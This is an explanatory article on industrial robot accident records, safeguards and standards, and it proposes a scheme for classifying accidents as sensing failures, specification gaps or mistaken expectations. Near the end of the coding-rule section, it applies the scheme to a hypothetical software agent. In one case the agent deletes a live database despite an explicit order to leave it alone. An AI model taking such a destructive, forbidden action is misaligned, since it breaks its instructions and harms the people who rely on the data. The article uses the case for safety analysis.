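# What accident records of industrial robots show about specification gaps, and what carries over to software agents

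## Industrial robots, their safeguards and their accident records

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools through a stored series of motions. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) traces these machines back to 1961, when a car plant began using one to lift parts out of a die casting machine. By 2023 companies had deployed more than 4.2 million worldwide, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, is believed to be the first person to die in an accident with an industrial robot. An arm that fetched parts struck him and continued its cycle, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

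More than forty years of accident records have accumulated since then, and they may hold lessons for software agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through several steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database or an email account. A software agent can't hit anyone, but it often works in a shared digital workspace, among files, databases, accounts or infrastructure that people can also change. There it can delete a table that a colleague still needs, or act on a file that someone altered a minute ago. The question is which of these causes of robot injuries recur among such agents: a wrong picture of the surroundings (a sensing failure), correct execution of a specification that was itself unsafe (a specification gap), or a person's false belief about what the machine would do (a mistaken expectation).

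### The machines

The classic robot is an arm bolted to the floor. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator for workplace safety, describes its parts in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors. A controller drives the arm, and a tool at the wrist, such as a gripper or a welding torch, does the work. A programmer sets up the task with a teach pendant, a handheld control used to move the arm to each position and store that position. The guarded area around the robot is called the robot cell.

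An industrial robot's arm can sweep quickly through a space much larger than its base. Its program may contain motions that occur only rarely, or may call a second program with a different speed or position, so a worker who has watched the same cycle all morning may not have seen everything the arm will do. An arm that is standing still may only be waiting for a signal to move.

Driverless vehicles carry loads around the same buildings. Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) follow set routes, while autonomous mobile robots plan their own and can steer around obstacles. The International Organization for Standardization's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023) calls each a "driverless industrial truck". These vehicles usually work without a fence, among pedestrians and forklifts. Some operate in fleets, and some carry a robot arm.

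In a collaborative application, people may share the robot's space while it runs. Vendors sell arms for this purpose as "cobots". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) avoids the word because only an application, never a robot alone, can be tested and approved as collaborative. OSHA warns that an arm that looks harmless and can lift only 3 kilograms can still be part of a very dangerous application, depending on what it is holding.

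### Safeguards

The main safeguard around a fixed arm is separation. A fence keeps people out, and an interlock switch on the gate stops the robot when somebody opens it. Where parts have to pass in and out, integrators fit a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening that stops the robot when something interrupts them. A laser scanner does a similar job over an area of floor by sweeping a beam across it and measuring the distance to whatever reflects the light.

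These devices trigger a protective stop, an automatic halt after which work can resume. A person has to start an emergency stop, typically by hitting a red button. Neither stop makes a robot safe to repair. In one form of protective stop, the monitored standstill, the motors keep their power while sensors monitor the area, and the robot may restart by itself once the sensors detect nobody inside. For repair and cleaning, the safeguard is lockout/tagout, in which the worker cuts the machine's energy supply and physically locks it off so that nobody else can switch it back on. A robot in standstill can look the same as one under lockout.

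One accident in OSHA's manual illustrates this difference. A worker from a service company cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. Nothing in the account suggests that a part was broken. OSHA lists as possible causes servicing during automatic operation, too little safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout.

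Some jobs, above all programming, have to be done with the power on. For these the robot is put in manual mode, in which it moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second and only while the programmer holds a three-position switch in the middle position. The arm stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or clenches it in a panic.

A driverless truck must carry its own safeguards. ISO defines a bumper as a pressure-sensitive device that signals the truck to stop on contact, and a virtual bumper as a sensor that covers one or more zones without contact and can make the truck stop, slow down or change its path. Some trucks also restart automatically once the obstruction has cleared. The condition of the zone in which the trucks run also has a significant effect on safety, so ISO devotes an annex to preparing it.

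Collaborative applications replace the fence with limits on motion. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before contact. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but its speed and force stay low enough not to injure them. A hand-guided robot moves only while a worker holds its control and leads it. Integrators often combine the first two methods so the arm can run fast when nobody is near.

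### Who specifies what

No single party specifies a whole installation. A manufacturer sells the arm, which ISO treats as partly completed machinery. An integrator, often a separate company, adds the gripper, conveyors, sensors and fences to make a working cell. The employer then runs and maintains it. ISO 10218 has one part for the manufacturer and one for the integrator, but none for the employer. In the United States, a third part, approved in October 2025, covers user requirements that The Robot Report describes as missing from the ISO standards. The American standards for guided vehicles (ANSI, 2019) and mobile robots (ANSI) also have sections for the user.

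| Standard | Machines | Main addressees |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Manufacturer |
| ISO 10218-2 | Robot applications and cells | Integrator |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Manufacturer, with an annex on the operating zone |
| R15.06 (US) | Industrial robots and cells | Parts 1 and 2 adopt ISO 10218; Part 3 is for the user |
| R15.08 (US) | Industrial mobile robots | Part 1 manufacturer, Part 2 integration and fleets, Part 3 user |
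| B56.5 (US) | Guided industrial vehicles | Part II user, Part III supplier and manufacturer |

These standards are voluntary, but an employer can bind an integrator to them by contract. OSHA's regulations, including the lockout/tagout rule, are law.

Much then depends on the risk assessment. The integrator must complete and document it before the cell goes into service and give it to the employer. The integrator starts with the intended use, lists every task people will perform, and identifies the hazards of each. OSHA wants the list to include tasks unrelated to the robot, such as changing a lamp above the cell. Two identical cells in one plant need separate assessments, because one may stand against a wall, where the arm could crush someone, and the other beside a walkway. The employer has to check on delivery that the cell meets the standard, train the workers, and keep confirming that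 the safety settings and conditions of use have not changed.

The manufacturer knows the arm but not the building where it will be used, and the integrator knows the building only as it was at handover. If a task is missing from the task list, such as the night shift's quick way of clearing a jam, it may have no safeguard even if every party met its own requirements.

### The records and their authors

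The broadest American record is a census of deaths by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to its handbook, *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, the census is meant to monitor the number and kinds of fatal work injuries and to find hazards where a rule may need revision. Government staff compile each case from documents written by others, such as death certificates, workers' compensation reports and news stories. They code the manner of injury and the object that inflicted it, and add a short narrative. The coding system has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the narratives for words such as "robot", "AGV" and "driverless", read the hits, and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. Layne could not search for brand names because the bureau removes them. In 11 of these cases, the narrative does not give the type of robot. The handbook lists no field for the state of a machine's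 safeguards or for the signal that set it moving.

Federal rules require employers to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission to OSHA within 24 hours, and OSHA can then decide whether to inspect. These severe injury reports usually describe the wound and the task better than the cause, because nobody has yet had time to examine the controller. Sanders and colleagues analysed the reports in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* and call for more structured and detailed narratives.

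Insurers use compensation claims to pay for treatment and lost wages, so the claims record diagnosis and cost well and include minor injuries that never reach the other registers. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) drew on claim narratives of one to three sentences. Three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related, including muscle strains from lifting parts or pushing robotic equipment. Narratives this short can leave the cause of an injury unclear. In one case, a worker on an automated guided vehicle reached underneath for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand. The researchers coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered, but their summary of the case does not include the reason the wheel moved, which would identify the failure.

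Investigation reports give the most detail about causes. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, has investigated robot deaths since 1984 under its Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation programme, and its *Robotics in the Workplace* recommends the reports as a source of advice on preventing similar deaths. Winfield and colleagues describe accident investigation in general as establishing what happened, explaining why and proposing changes, separately from any attempt to assign blame. OSHA's inspectors also investigate, but they look for violations, so their files may contain little about a hazard that no rule covers. Someone investigating a robot cell may have only witnesses and whatever data the controller kept, whereas air accident investigators can draw on a flight recorder that stores thousands of measurements.

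Lawyers and their experts produce the court file to establish or resist liability. It can contain material found nowhere else, such as design documents, manuals and sworn testimony about who knew what. It also has gaps, because each side submits what helps its case and a settlement can end the matter before anyone has established the cause. In the United States, workers' compensation bars most suits by injured workers against their own employer, so the defendant is usually the manufacturer or the integrator, which has a strong incentive to stress the employer's mistakes.

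### Counts without a denominator

None of these records measures risk, which is the number of accidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as the number of robots in use or the hours people spend near them. Layne found nine robot-related deaths in the United States in 1998–2002 and nine again in 2013–2017. Worldwide, the number of industrial robots installed each year rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If the number of robots in American plants had also grown eightfold between the two periods, the risk per robot would have fallen by seven eighths. But the risk per hour of exposure would not have changed if people had spent the same number of hours within reach of a moving arm in both periods.

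We can't use the installation figures to choose between these readings, because they cover the whole world and count new machines rather than machines in use. Many of the people killed were doing maintenance, so the most useful denominator would be hours of maintenance inside the cell, which neither the census nor the claims data include. The 51% fall in Ohio claims between 2001 and 2020 is also ambiguous. It could reflect safer robots, fewer insured workers near them, or fewer injured workers filing claims.

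Even the count of deaths is uncertain. Winfield and colleagues cite an earlier NIOSH count of 61 robot-related deaths for 1992–2015, while Layne counted 41 over a period two years longer. There is no agreed definition of a robot, so each count depends on its author's search terms and judgement. An accident rate for software agents would divide by the number of runs or, better, by the number of runs in which an agent could change something that other people relied on.

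## How to tell sensing failures, specification gaps and mistaken expectations apart

If a robot fails to stop for a crawling worker, its scanner may be faulty, or the scanner may work but be mounted too high to detect the worker, at a height the standard allowed. The injury would be the same in both cases, and the one-line entry in an accident register probably would be too. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the robot was required to do and what its designers assumed about its surroundings. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a way to write both down.

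### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition in the machine's surroundings that the customer wants to be true. For example, people who use a lift want the car to come to their floor when they press the button. The lift's computer can't observe the car itself, but it can switch the motor on and off, set the motor's direction, and read a sensor at each floor. A specification covers only this interface. It states which signals the computer must send, given the signals it has received.

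How the signals relate to the car's movement depends on the lift itself. In Jackson's example, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting in the upward direction, and it travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If it travelled 20 inches instead, the computer could follow its specification exactly and still leave the passengers facing a wall.

Jackson puts this relation into a formula. With W for the assumptions about the world (Jackson's own letter is E, for environment), S for the specification and R for the requirement, it reads:

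W, S ⊢ R

The symbol means that R must follow from W and S by logic alone. So anything else the designers rely on about the surroundings has to go into W, where somebody can check it.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) applies the idea to a zoo turnstile. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The computer receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it receives no signal when a visitor enters. The designers therefore need two facts about turnstiles: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. With these facts in W, a rule about coins and locks is enough to meet the requirement. But a child who climbs over the barrier enters without pushing it, so entries can exceed payments even though the coin slot, the lock and the computer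 all work.

An assumption about the usual setting may not always hold, so it is less safe than one that states a law of physics. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, singles out assumptions that prescribe what people will do but that the machine can't enforce, and suggests backing them with written procedures. In a robot cell, one such assumption is that technicians lock out the power before they touch the arm.

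Jackson points out that W has to describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is running, and that a new machine changes people's habits in ways that are hard to predict. If a new fence makes every jam take two minutes longer to clear, workers may start reaching through it, and an assumption that was true when the integrator wrote it down could be false within a month.

### Three classes from one formula

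Jackson and Zave's formula is a natural starting point for classifying accidents, although they wanted to write better specifications and did not classify accidents themselves. An injury means that R has failed, so we can ask where the argument for R went wrong.

In a sensing failure, the machine violates S because its information about its surroundings is wrong. In a specification gap, the machine meets S, but W and S together do not ensure R, either because something in W is false or because S lacks a rule needed for R. In a mistaken expectation, a person acts on a false belief about S, for example that the arm will stay still when S requires it to move.

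A designer's false belief about people counts as a specification gap, since it is part of W. A mistaken expectation is a false belief about the machine held by somebody who works with it or near it. The two can occur together, as when a designer assumes that everyone will read a yellow lamp as "waiting" and a technician reads it as "off".

To judge whether a person's expectation was mistaken, we should compare it with the specification, not with what the machine did. Suppose a worker steps in front of a scanner, trusting it to stop the arm, and the scanner fails to detect them. The worker was wrong about what would happen but right about the specification. If we counted that as a mistaken expectation, the category would include almost everyone hit by a malfunctioning robot.

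The classification also depends on what counts as part of the machine. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers may include the sensors early in a project and later restrict the machine to its software. If only the software counts, a scanner that misses a person breaks the assumption in W that the signal changes whenever a person is present, and every sensing failure becomes a specification gap. For accident records it makes more sense to count the sensors as part of the machine. S then requires the robot to stop when a leg enters the scanner's field, and a scanner that misses a leg it was rated to detect violates S.

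Software can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate sensor readings. When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in September 1993, its software checked for signs that it was on the ground before releasing the systems that slow it down. According to slides by Thomas (2018), a safety engineer, the thresholds were 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft came down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid over the wet runway without turning fast enough. Reverse thrust came on 9 seconds late, 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway, and two people died. Nothing in this account suggests that the sensors misread the weight or the wheel speed. The assumption that an aircraft on the ground always shows both signs was false, so this was a specification gap. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

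Other cases are hard to classify. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The vibration produced a touchdown signal, so the computer shut off the thruster in mid-air and the spacecraft crashed. This was a sensing failure if the specification required a sensor that could tell touchdown from vibration, but a specification gap if it required the computer to act on any signal from the legs. We would need the sensor's specification to decide.

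### A scanner and three accidents

A numerical example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the fence around a robot arm has one opening, where a laser scanner watches a strip of floor in front of the arm. The strip has to be deep enough for the arm to stop before anyone who walks in can reach it. ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), calls this depth the separation distance, which is the minimum distance between the place where a person triggers the scanner and the hazard zone, where the arm can hurt someone.

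DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives the current formula. With D for the distance, it is:

D = K × T + reach + Z

K is the speed of approach, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second, a walking pace. T is the time from detection until the danger has ended. The reach is how far a body can extend past the edge of the field before the scanner reacts. It is 1.2 metres for someone leaning over a horizontal field with an outstretched arm. Z is an allowance for things such as measurement error. If the robot arm stops 0.5 seconds after detection and Z is 0.1 metres, the strip must be 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.1 metres deep.

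Older guidance can give a smaller figure. *Parallel approach*, a calculation aid from the sensor maker Leuze, sets the reach at 1.2 metres minus 0.4 times the height of the field, with a minimum of 0.85 metres. That minimum applies only when the field is at least 0.875 metres above the floor. An integrator who used the minimum for a field at ankle height would place the boundary about a third of a metre too close. The scanner would then work as configured, and an injury would trace back to a specification gap, although the underlying cause was an arithmetic error.

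In Jackson's terms, R is that nobody gets into the hazard zone while the arm is moving. S is that the arm stops within 0.5 seconds when a leg enters the field, and moves again only after someone outside presses reset while the field is clear. W includes the assumptions that people enter on foot through the field, walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second and reach no further than 1.2 metres.

In the first accident, the scanner does not detect a technician for the first metre of the strip. When it reacts, the technician is 1.1 metres from the hazard zone and covers another 0.8 metres before the robot arm stops. That leaves 0.3 metres, and an outstretched arm can reach 0.9 metres past the boundary. If the scanner was rated to detect a leg of that size and reflectivity, this is a sensing failure, because the machine violated S as a result of incorrect sensor data. If the technician's trousers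 were darker than the rating covered, the scanner met its specification and the gap lies in the choice of scanner.

In the second accident, nothing malfunctions. A technician crosses the strip, the arm stops, and the technician walks on to the gripper, which is in an area the scanner doesn't cover. A colleague outside sees a clear field and presses reset. The arm starts, as S requires. This is a specification gap, because the designers had assumed that an empty strip meant an empty cell, or that whoever pressed the button could see the whole floor. ISO now requires additional measures against an unexpected reset or restart wherever a whole person can get inside the safeguarded space.

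The colleague was also wrong, but about where the technician was. The colleague knew that the button would start the robot, so this was not a mistaken expectation. The technician may have had one, believing that the arm would stay stopped as long as anybody was inside. We would need a statement from the technician or a witness to know.

For the third accident, suppose the cell has a maintenance key that suspends the scanner, and a written rule that technicians lock out the power before using the key. A technician sees that the arm is still, assumes it is switched off, turns the key and starts cleaning the gripper. But the arm is waiting for a part. When one arrives, the arm moves, as S requires with the power on and the scanner suspended. This is a mistaken expectation, because the technician was wrong about what the machine would do. It is harder to tell whether it was also a specification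 gap, because the designers had relied on people obeying the lockout rule.

If a worn brake made the arm take 0.8 seconds to stop, someone walking could cover 1.28 metres in that time and then reach another 1.2, nearly 0.4 metres more than the strip allows. The machine would violate S even though it had sensed the technician correctly. Programming errors can have the same effect, and Jackson treats them as a separate kind of failure from errors in the requirements. None of the three classes covers such faults, so they need their own label.

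### How good are the assumptions about people?

The insurers' research institute has measured part of W in this example. It had 20 people work beside a virtual robot and, DGUV reports, confirmed the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The test was worth doing because the speeds in the standard come partly from old studies of people feeding machines such as presses.

The assumption about crawling was much less accurate. The 2010 edition of the standard allowed a detection field to be up to 300 millimetres above the floor. The institute asked 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over, the youngest people the standard covers, to crawl under an invisible field at that height, and 41 did. At 250 millimetres, 30 out of 41 got through, and at 200 millimetres only one did. The current edition sets the limit at 200 millimetres where the device is used only to detect people entering with their whole body,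 and allows 300 only if a risk assessment shows that this is enough.

In 2015, a worker who crawled under a 300-millimetre field would have been hurt even though the cell complied with the standard and the scanner worked. This is a very clear specification gap, because the injury could have happened without anyone at the plant doing anything wrong. In a trade interview, Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), a safety consultant at Leuze explains that the standard's revision also drew on the record of workplace accidents, so accident records have helped to correct W for later machines.

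Designers can also make W less demanding by assuming that a person might move towards the robot at any moment. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting human behaviour among the known difficulties of risk assessment and describes this assumption as the usual way around it. But the assumption leads to larger fields, which stop the robot more often when nobody is in danger, and DGUV warns that unwanted stops give people a reason to tamper with the safeguard. A designer who ignores this warning is assuming that people will leave the safeguard alone, which may well be false.

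### Mode errors and automation surprises

Mistaking a waiting robot for one that is switched off is a mode error, a term familiar from research on cockpit automation, notably by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the machine's current one. For example, cleaning the gripper is fine under lockout but dangerous while the robot waits for a part. Mode errors become more likely when a machine has many modes, switches between them by itself, or looks the same in several of them.

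In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2020) describes a comparable accident in which an airliner struck a sea wall, though he warns that his account is oversimplified. The pilot raised the nose at low airspeed, believing that thrust was increasing or would increase to match. The command would have made sense if the automation had been managing thrust that way.

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Mode errors often lead to one, but so do other failures. A robot that lunges because of a broken sensor surprises even people who understand it perfectly. Accident narratives often contain phrases like "the robot moved unexpectedly", which show only that someone was surprised. To call the accident a mistaken expectation, we also need to know that the movement followed the specification.

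### STPA and ISO 21448

Other methods use different categories. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for hazards in a design before anyone gets hurt. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives engineers practical guidance on using it. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, diagram who or what controls each process, and check which control actions could be unsafe. The slide set *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: a controller fails to give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives a safe one too early or too late, or stops a safe one too soon or applies it too long.

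The analysts then ask how each unsafe action could come about. Every controller, whether a computer or a person, acts on a process model, which is its current picture of what it controls. According to the slides, accidents often happen when this model is incorrect. In the reset-button accident, the unsafe command was "start" while someone was inside the cell. The colleague who gave it had an incorrect process model: they thought the cell was empty, and the only feedback came from a scanner that didn't cover the whole floor.

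STPA therefore records the colleague's false belief about the cell, which the three classes leave out. The classes also lump together flaws that STPA would separate, such as a missing sensor and a bad rule. But the classes are easier to count, because STPA produces a list of scenarios for one system, and such lists would be hard to add up across hundreds of short accident narratives.

Under both approaches, a machine can do harm without failing. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) write in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* that STPA makes it easier to find cases in which a cobot's function works and the system requirements are satisfied, but the result is still an unsafe state.

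ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. Their causes include insufficient specification and insufficient performance, as when an intact camera can't cope with low sun. The standard also covers misuse that the designers could reasonably have foreseen. Broken components and similar faults are covered by ISO 26262 instead.

| Class | Nearest match in STPA | Nearest match in ISO 21448 |
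|---|---|---|
| Sensing failure | A machine's process model is wrong because of bad feedback | Insufficient performance; a broken sensor falls under ISO 26262 |
| Specification gap | The control rule is flawed, or the design lacks feedback that the rule needs | Insufficient specification |
| Mistaken expectation | A person's process model of the machine is wrong | Foreseeable misuse, in part |

The matches are approximate. When low sun dazzles a vehicle's camera, this counts as a sensing failure if the camera's specification included working in such light, and as a specification gap if it did not and the designers deployed the vehicle anyway.

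### Where the scheme runs into trouble

Most accidents have more than one cause. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a collision as the product of a hazard, such as an arm moving toward a shared area, and a condition in the environment, such as an operator heading to the same place. Neither is enough to cause the collision alone. If people classifying accidents have to pick one main cause, they will choose by taste or by who is blamed in the report. It is better to allow several labels per accident and accept that the percentages will add up to more than 100.

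Hindsight is a more serious problem. If the machine met S and somebody was still hurt, then W and S did not secure R. By that standard, the accident involving the technician with the maintenance key came from a specification gap, since the designers could have required a key that turns only when the power is off. Even the blind scanner could count as one, because a second scanner would have detected the technician. Once we know how an accident happened, we can always write a requirement that would have prevented it, so every accident would be classed as a specification gap.

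The remedy is to ask for evidence other than the injury itself. This could be a risk assessment that omits the task, a standard in force that called for the missing safeguard, earlier incidents of the same kind, or a test like the one with the schoolchildren. In the maintenance key case, if technicians at that plant routinely used the key without locking out, the designers' assumption was false in general and the accident gets both labels. Knowing that people sometimes break rules is not enough, because that would apply to every accident.

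Obstacle analysis, a technique van Lamsweerde describes, can supply such evidence. The analyst supposes that an assumption is false and works backwards to conditions that would make it so. Experts then judge how likely and how serious those conditions are. For example, a car might release its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. Starting the air conditioner also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the car may release the brake while the driver is still parked. An engineer could find this problem through analysis before it caused an accident. If the same analysis of a robot cell reveals a likely obstacle, "specification gap" is a fair label, even if nobody did the analysis at the time.

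This demand for evidence biases the counts for young technologies. Coders can check a design against standards and risk assessments, but these are scarcer in young fields than in mature ones. Coders will therefore more often classify gaps in young technologies as undecided, so a low count there may reflect thin documentation.

Some specification gaps are documented. ISO leaves running, jumping and falling out of its calculation. In the example cell, someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres before the arm stopped and could then reach 0.6 metres past the boundary of the hazard zone. The insurers' older leaflet, DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), points out that common scanners have an unprotected area along the edge of the field, which manufacturers describe in their instructions and users have to add to the distance.

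An injury to a runner is still a specification gap, because the machine worked as specified and W was false. But the committee knew about this limit and published it, so the gap was not an oversight. ISO's procedure also makes whoever positions the safeguard responsible for confirming that the application fits the assumptions. If the cell stands beside a corridor where late-shift workers run to catch their bus, the integrator should have noticed. Such cases belong under "specification gap", with the note "accepted limit".

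### A coding rule

The coder answers "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" for each class separately, and an accident can have more than one "yes".

1. Establish S as it stood on the day of the accident, including the program, the safety settings and the rated performance of the sensors. Later changes by the employer count as part of S.
2. Code a sensing failure if the machine departed from S because its picture of the surroundings was wrong. If it departed from S for some other reason, such as a worn brake or a programming error, code "other fault".
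3. Code a specification gap if the machine met S in the step that led to the harm, and the coder can name the missing requirement or the false assumption and support it with evidence other than the injury. Add "accepted limit" if a standard or manual had already declared it.
4. Code a mistaken expectation if the record shows what the person believed about the machine, or leaves only one plausible reading of the person's actions, and S contradicts that belief.
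5. Where the record is too thin to answer, code "cannot be determined". Silence in a record does not count as a "no".

In the accident from OSHA's manual, a worker cleaned a sensor's reflector and the robot resumed its path. The sensor worked once the reflector was clean, so nothing indicates a sensing failure in the step that hurt the worker. OSHA mentions too little safeguarding, which tentatively supports a specification gap. The worker may have thought the robot was off, or known it was on and expected to finish in time. The account doesn't establish which, so the answer for mistaken expectation is "cannot be determined".

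For a software agent, S consists of its instructions, permissions and tool settings, and its sensing consists of whatever it reads from files, databases and command output. If an agent deletes a live database because a query wrongly listed it as unused, that is a sensing failure if its instructions protected live databases. If the instructions told it to delete everything on the list, and nobody had considered that the list might be out of date, the fault is in the specification. If the agent reads the list correctly, has an explicit order to leave the database alone and deletes it anyway, that is an "other fault", because it departed from S despite having accurate information.

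## What registers of deaths, injuries and claims count

Four sets of records are large enough to show patterns in robot accidents, but they contain little of the information needed to distinguish sensing failures, specification gaps and mistaken expectations. Three are from the United States and cover the deaths that Layne confirmed, the severe injuries that Sanders and colleagues analysed in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, and the Ohio compensation claims that Suresh and colleagues reviewed. The fourth is from South Korea, where Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) collected 369 accidents from government statistics and investigation reports for *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

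| Record | Period | What qualifies | Cases | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US death census | 1992–2017 | Fatal injury at work | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 |
| OSHA severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | Amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission | 77 accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | Claim to the state insurer | 1,076 claims | 937 | 64 |
| Korean accident records | 2009–2019 | Injury to a robot operator | 369 accidents | Not given | Not given |

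In the other 75 Ohio claims, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was mobile. The American figures should not be added together, because the records overlap. An Ohio worker who lost a finger to a robot in 2016 could appear in both the OSHA reports and the claims.

### How an accident gets into a register

The word "robot" appears in 36 of Layne's 41 narratives, and Layne found the other five with search terms such as "laser guided". Layne thinks 41 may be an undercount, because some narratives contain little detail and the search left out words such as "manipulator" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot).

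Layne also had to decide which of the hits counted as robot deaths. A fatal fall during maintenance on a robot would count, even if the robot never moved, but a death would not if the narrative mentioned robots only as part of the person's usual job.

These decisions probably explain why NIOSH (2017) had earlier published a much higher count, 61 deaths, when it announced its new robotics research centre. According to a trade magazine report, ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), that count came from the same census that Layne used, so at least 20 of the 61 deaths must be missing from Layne's count.

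NIOSH's announcement doesn't describe a method, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Most likely, the earlier count used a looser definition or the search results were reviewed less strictly. Keyword searches do bring up irrelevant deaths. For example, the keyword "Robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023. NIOSH staff have since adopted the lower figure. Carr (2023) gives 41 in *NIOSH Robotics Research in Other Industries*, a set of slides from the same research centre.

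The OSHA reports cover only 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same reports. The other 22 enforce their own workplace rules, and their injuries are not in the dataset. Michigan is one of the 22, although it and Ohio had the most deaths in Layne's count, with six each.

Ohio's state insurer covers about two thirds of the state's workers. It leaves out the self-employed, many temporary and contract workers, and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. One of the 1,076 claims led to death benefits, whereas Layne counted six deaths in Ohio. Some of those six may have occurred before 2001, when the claims data begin. Self-insurance may also explain part of the difference, because 29 of the 41 deaths nationwide happened at employers with more than 100 workers, and the largest of these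 employers may have insured themselves.

Lee and colleagues report 27 to 49 robot accidents a year in Korea, but they place the lowest year in 2007, outside the period they studied. They also report that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. This comparison uses raw counts, which depend on how many robots each country uses and how fully it reports injuries.

### Stationary, mobile and "collaborative" robots

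Mobile robots account for 17% of the deaths, 30% of the severe accidents and 6% of the Ohio claims. These shares are hard to compare because the OSHA reports of severe accidents begin in 2015, when driverless vehicles were more common than in the 1990s, while the other two records go back much further. The Ohio data also leave out most very large employers, which may include operators of big automated warehouses. We would need records from the same years and workplaces to tell whether mobile robots cause fewer but more serious injuries than other robots.

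The OSHA reports show that stationary and mobile robots cause different injuries. The 54 accidents with stationary robots led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 accidents with mobile robots led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. One would expect this difference, since a stationary robot's arm works at bench height and a mobile robot runs along the floor.

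Amputations are prominent partly because employers must report them. In Ohio, where minor injuries also count, open wounds and bruises make up about 42% of the 1,516 diagnoses, and fewer than five are amputations.

Sanders and colleagues also did a thematic analysis of the OSHA narratives, labeling passages of text and looking for recurring patterns. They chose some themes in advance and drew others from the reports, and looked at what people were doing, what set off the accident and what contributed to it. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that being pinched or pinned is among the most frequent mechanisms in OSHA data on stationary robots.

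Sanders and colleagues conclude from this analysis that workplaces need guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. An employer's short report is unlikely to include the sensor's rating, so readers probably can't tell from it whether an injury to an undetected hand was a sensing failure or a specification gap.

Suresh and colleagues coded 75.7% of the Ohio claims as "collaborative". The reviewers could choose only between "autonomous/automatic", "collaborative" and "undetermined". They used "collaborative" for applications such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding, all of which ordinary industrial robots also perform, so the figure is not a count of cobots.

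Many of the robots labeled "collaborative" were probably conventional arms that someone was loading, adjusting or working beside. Only 34 claims are coded as autonomous or automatic and 227 as undetermined, so at least 676 of the 937 claims involving fixed robots must carry the collaborative label. Yet the safety standards for collaborative arms date from 2012 and 2016, and factory claims were about three times as numerous in 2001 as in 2020. The label describes the worker's involvement with the robot and doesn't show that anyone designed the robot or its task for sharing space with people.

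### Injuries in which the robot did not move

Many of the Ohio injuries had nothing to do with what a robot sensed or did. Overexertion, such as a back strain from lifting robot parts, accounted for 222 claims. Falls, slips and trips accounted for 114, and exposure to harmful substances or environments for 93.

Contact with objects and equipment is the largest group, with 623 claims. In 165 of these, the worker struck against something, such as by bumping into a stationary arm. In another 301, an object or piece of equipment struck the worker, and in 144 it caught or squeezed them. The last two groups make up 41% of all claims, but the object was not always the robot and could have been a part that fell from a gripper.

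The deaths fit the three classes better. Layne found that in 32 of the 41, the robot struck or otherwise touched the person while moving under its own power. Most of the Korean accidents are also of this kind. In 191, somebody was caught or crushed, and another 134 were collisions or impacts.

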